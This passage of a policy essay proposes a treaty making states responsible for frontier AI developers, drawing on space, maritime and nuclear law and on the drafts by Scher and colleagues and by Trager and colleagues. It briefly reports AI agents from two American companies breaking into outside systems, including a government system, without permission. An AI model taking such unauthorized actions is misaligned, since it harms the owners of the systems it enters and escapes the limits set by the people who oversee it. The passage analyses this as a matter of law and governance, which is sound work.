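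The law of the sea shows one way to set a threshold. Von der Dunk recalls that territorial waters once reached as far as a cannon on the shore could fire. Artillery improved, and some countries had better guns than others, so states settled on a flat 12 nautical miles. A flat number works less well for AI, because the same amount of computing produces more capable models every year. Suppose a treaty required authorization above 10^26 operations, the figure in the American state laws. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as estimated, then after five years a developer could use about 4 × 10^23 operations to match a model that originally took 10^26.

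The threshold therefore belongs in an annex that the parties can revise quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval.

Computing power should not be the only trigger, because testing a model trained with modest computing power can still be dangerous. The annex could define a hazardous test as one that gives an agent hacking tools or connects a model to the live internet without its full safeguards.

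### After the weights are released

Satellite regulators face a milder form of the problem of controlling model weights after release. Nobody can steer a satellite once it runs out of fuel, so the regulator asks for a disposal plan before launch. Similarly, someone will remove a released model's safeguards, so an AI regulator would need to test what the model can do without them before release, and refuse permission if the result is too dangerous.

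The developer's state can still supervise to some extent, by requiring the company to report misuse it hears about and by passing on warnings to other governments. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would also cover some later changes to a model, because it counts any further training of an existing model as a new training run, which needs approval above 10^22 operations. This would apply to a group that substantially improved a released model, but removing safeguards takes far less computing.

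If a state remained responsible under paragraph 1 for everything anybody did with a released model, it would almost certainly ban release. Supporters of open models would object that having a clear rule does not justify a ban, and they have a point, because most uses of released models are harmless. Paragraph 5 avoids this by making the state responsible only for the care it took in deciding to allow release. It should also apply to stolen weights, so that responsibility would depend on whether officials had required adequate security. The disadvantage is that a victim may have no state or company to claim against and would have to rely on the fund in paragraph 7.

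### Results or care

Lawyers still disagree over whether Article VI makes a state responsible for a company's breach or only for failing to supervise the company. Nelson raises the possibility in Völkerrechtsblog that the wording was deliberately loose, so that Washington and Moscow could sign the same text and read it differently. Negotiators of an AI treaty would be tempted to do the same. The ambiguity has caused little trouble in space because no court has had to resolve it. It would cause trouble sooner in AI, since agents from two American companies broke into outside systems before the end of July 2026.

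The draft gives a state an obligation of result for what the developer does itself and an obligation of due diligence for what others do with the developer's models. Under paragraph 1, Australia would only have had to show that OpenAI's agent entered a government system without permission. It would not have needed evidence of what American officials knew, and the breach would not have depended on the amount of damage. The United States would have owed an acknowledgement and perhaps assurances about future tests, but very little money.

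Governments may object to such a treaty because it would make them responsible for accidents no regulator could have prevented. A state would usually owe no more than an apology for a blameless breach, but it would owe more if the accident did real damage. Somebody has to bear that loss, and it makes more sense for it to fall on the country that taxes and regulates the developer than on a country that had no say in the project.

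A rule of care would be easier for states to accept and could still be worth having. It would need to list what care includes, or the parties would dispute the standard. Presuming a breach when a covered activity took place without authorization would also help. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly presumes that any unauthorized development over its limits is aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent.

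### Existing treaties and proposals

Existing agreements and proposals differ widely in how far they would hold a state responsible for private companies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in 2024, requires the least. States must apply it in full only to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each state must address the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking other measures.

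Hoxtell traces this choice to the negotiations. The EU wanted the obligations to cover companies unless a state opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, said it could accept binding rules only on public use of AI. Norway has since declared that it will apply the obligations to private actors, and Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will use its AI Act to apply them to companies that sell or use AI within the EU. None of these declarations gives Kenya a claim if a European AI agent enters its tax office's systems.

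The convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's 27 states are members, but the EU itself is not, and it has decided to join alone on their behalf. The remaining ratifications will therefore have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

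A framework convention of this kind sets general duties and leaves the details for later. This approach worked for the ozone layer, where the 1985 Vienna Convention contained no firm limits on chemicals and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The comparison is encouraging in one respect, since only a few companies make frontier models, as was true of the chemicals. But some governments regard frontier models as a source of military power, which none did with refrigerants.

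*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes something closer to an enforceable duty of care. A new international organization would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies, after checking whether their regulators apply the standards. The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering efforts. Participating states would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to them. This would address a weakness of Article VI, under which nobody checks a government's supervision until something goes wrong.

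A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that warns of human extinction from AI, would make states stop some AI development altogether. Each party would promise not to carry out training above 10^24 operations or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover models weaker than many already in use.

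It is unclear whether "not permit" requires a government to ensure that no forbidden training run occurs. A government arguably has not permitted a run it could not have discovered, and the draft separately requires a party that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it. The training limits also would not address an existing agent that breaks into a foreign website, so they would complement an AI version of Article VI but could not replace it.

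Compensation needs its own rules, because damage can occur even when a state meets every duty. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) identifies strict liability, pooled funds and channelling as principles that a system for cross-border AI harm could borrow, but does not propose a specific institution. Channelling comes mainly from nuclear law, which directs claims to the operator of the power plant even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. For AI harm, channelling would spare victims from working out whether the developer, the customer or a software supplier was at fault.

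Tran expects private insurance to handle harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses. Catastrophes would exceed what insurers can pay, and states might have to cover the excess, as some do for nuclear accidents. Tran doubts whether the public should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. Developers could address that concern by financing a fund for the excess themselves, for example in proportion to the computing they use for training. Oil companies and other importers already pay into international funds for victims of tanker spills, according to how much oil they receive.

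### States that refuse to sign

The most obvious objection to such a treaty is that the countries that matter most would stay out. The United States refused binding rules on private companies even in a human rights treaty it helped write. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, currently sees no viable way to turn even widely accepted space norms into binding law, and writes that no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision. If states cannot write a binding rule on clearing orbital debris, which they broadly agree is needed, a treaty on AI seems unlikely.

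Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, each government supervises its own companies, and no foreign inspector enters a launch site. An AI version would require much less of Washington and Beijing than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which provides for on-site inspectors and for which they concede the political will does not exist. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators were reluctant in the Council of Europe talks because they had no legislation on private AI to rely on and did not want to get ahead of Congress. If Congress passed a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, the United States could accept a duty to authorize without much further change at home.

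Trager and colleagues would start with a smaller group of willing states and use access to their markets to attract others. This would work well against a small country that hoped to host unregulated labs, but badly against the United States or China, because a coalition without them would have to ban software its own businesses depend on. The rule on data centres in paragraph 4 is a more realistic form of pressure, because parties could refuse to host unauthorized training for American companies while still buying their products.

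### Companies and governments drawing closer

Some critics of state responsibility worry that it shields companies. If Kenya can claim against Canada, Kenyan officials may settle the claim through diplomats, and the company may never face a court. The draft's insurance rule reduces this danger, and the treaty should also specify that a state's responsibility leaves the company's liability intact. In a comment on Nelson's article, Márquez Carrasco argues that a state can supervise properly only if companies assess their own risks and report on them. On that view, the state's duty adds to the company's duties instead of replacing them.

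A government that is responsible for a lab may also want to control it. Officials would have a legal reason to demand access to models, seats on boards and advance knowledge of research, and intelligence agencies would want the same access. Scher and colleagues admit that centralized monitoring could serve authoritarian purposes, but reply that the present course is worse, since one company could build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. That reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon. A treaty about intrusions and accidents needs a more ordinary safeguard, such as a civilian regulator that may use what it learns only for safety. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators to international inspectors, partly to keep states from using inspections to obtain a rival's technology.

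### Labs that move

Labs could respond to strict supervision by leaving, as The Metals Company did when it turned from the Seabed Authority to American regulators. A lab could move its headquarters fairly easily, but its computers would be much harder to move. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) only in monitored facilities. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, so a government would notice if a lab's staff began to emigrate. With the export controls on chips that Trager and colleagues propose, a country outside the treaty could offer a lab lenient rules but not enough computing power.

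These measures depend on the countries that control the chips joining the treaty. If the United States stayed out, most frontier labs could avoid the treaty without relocating.
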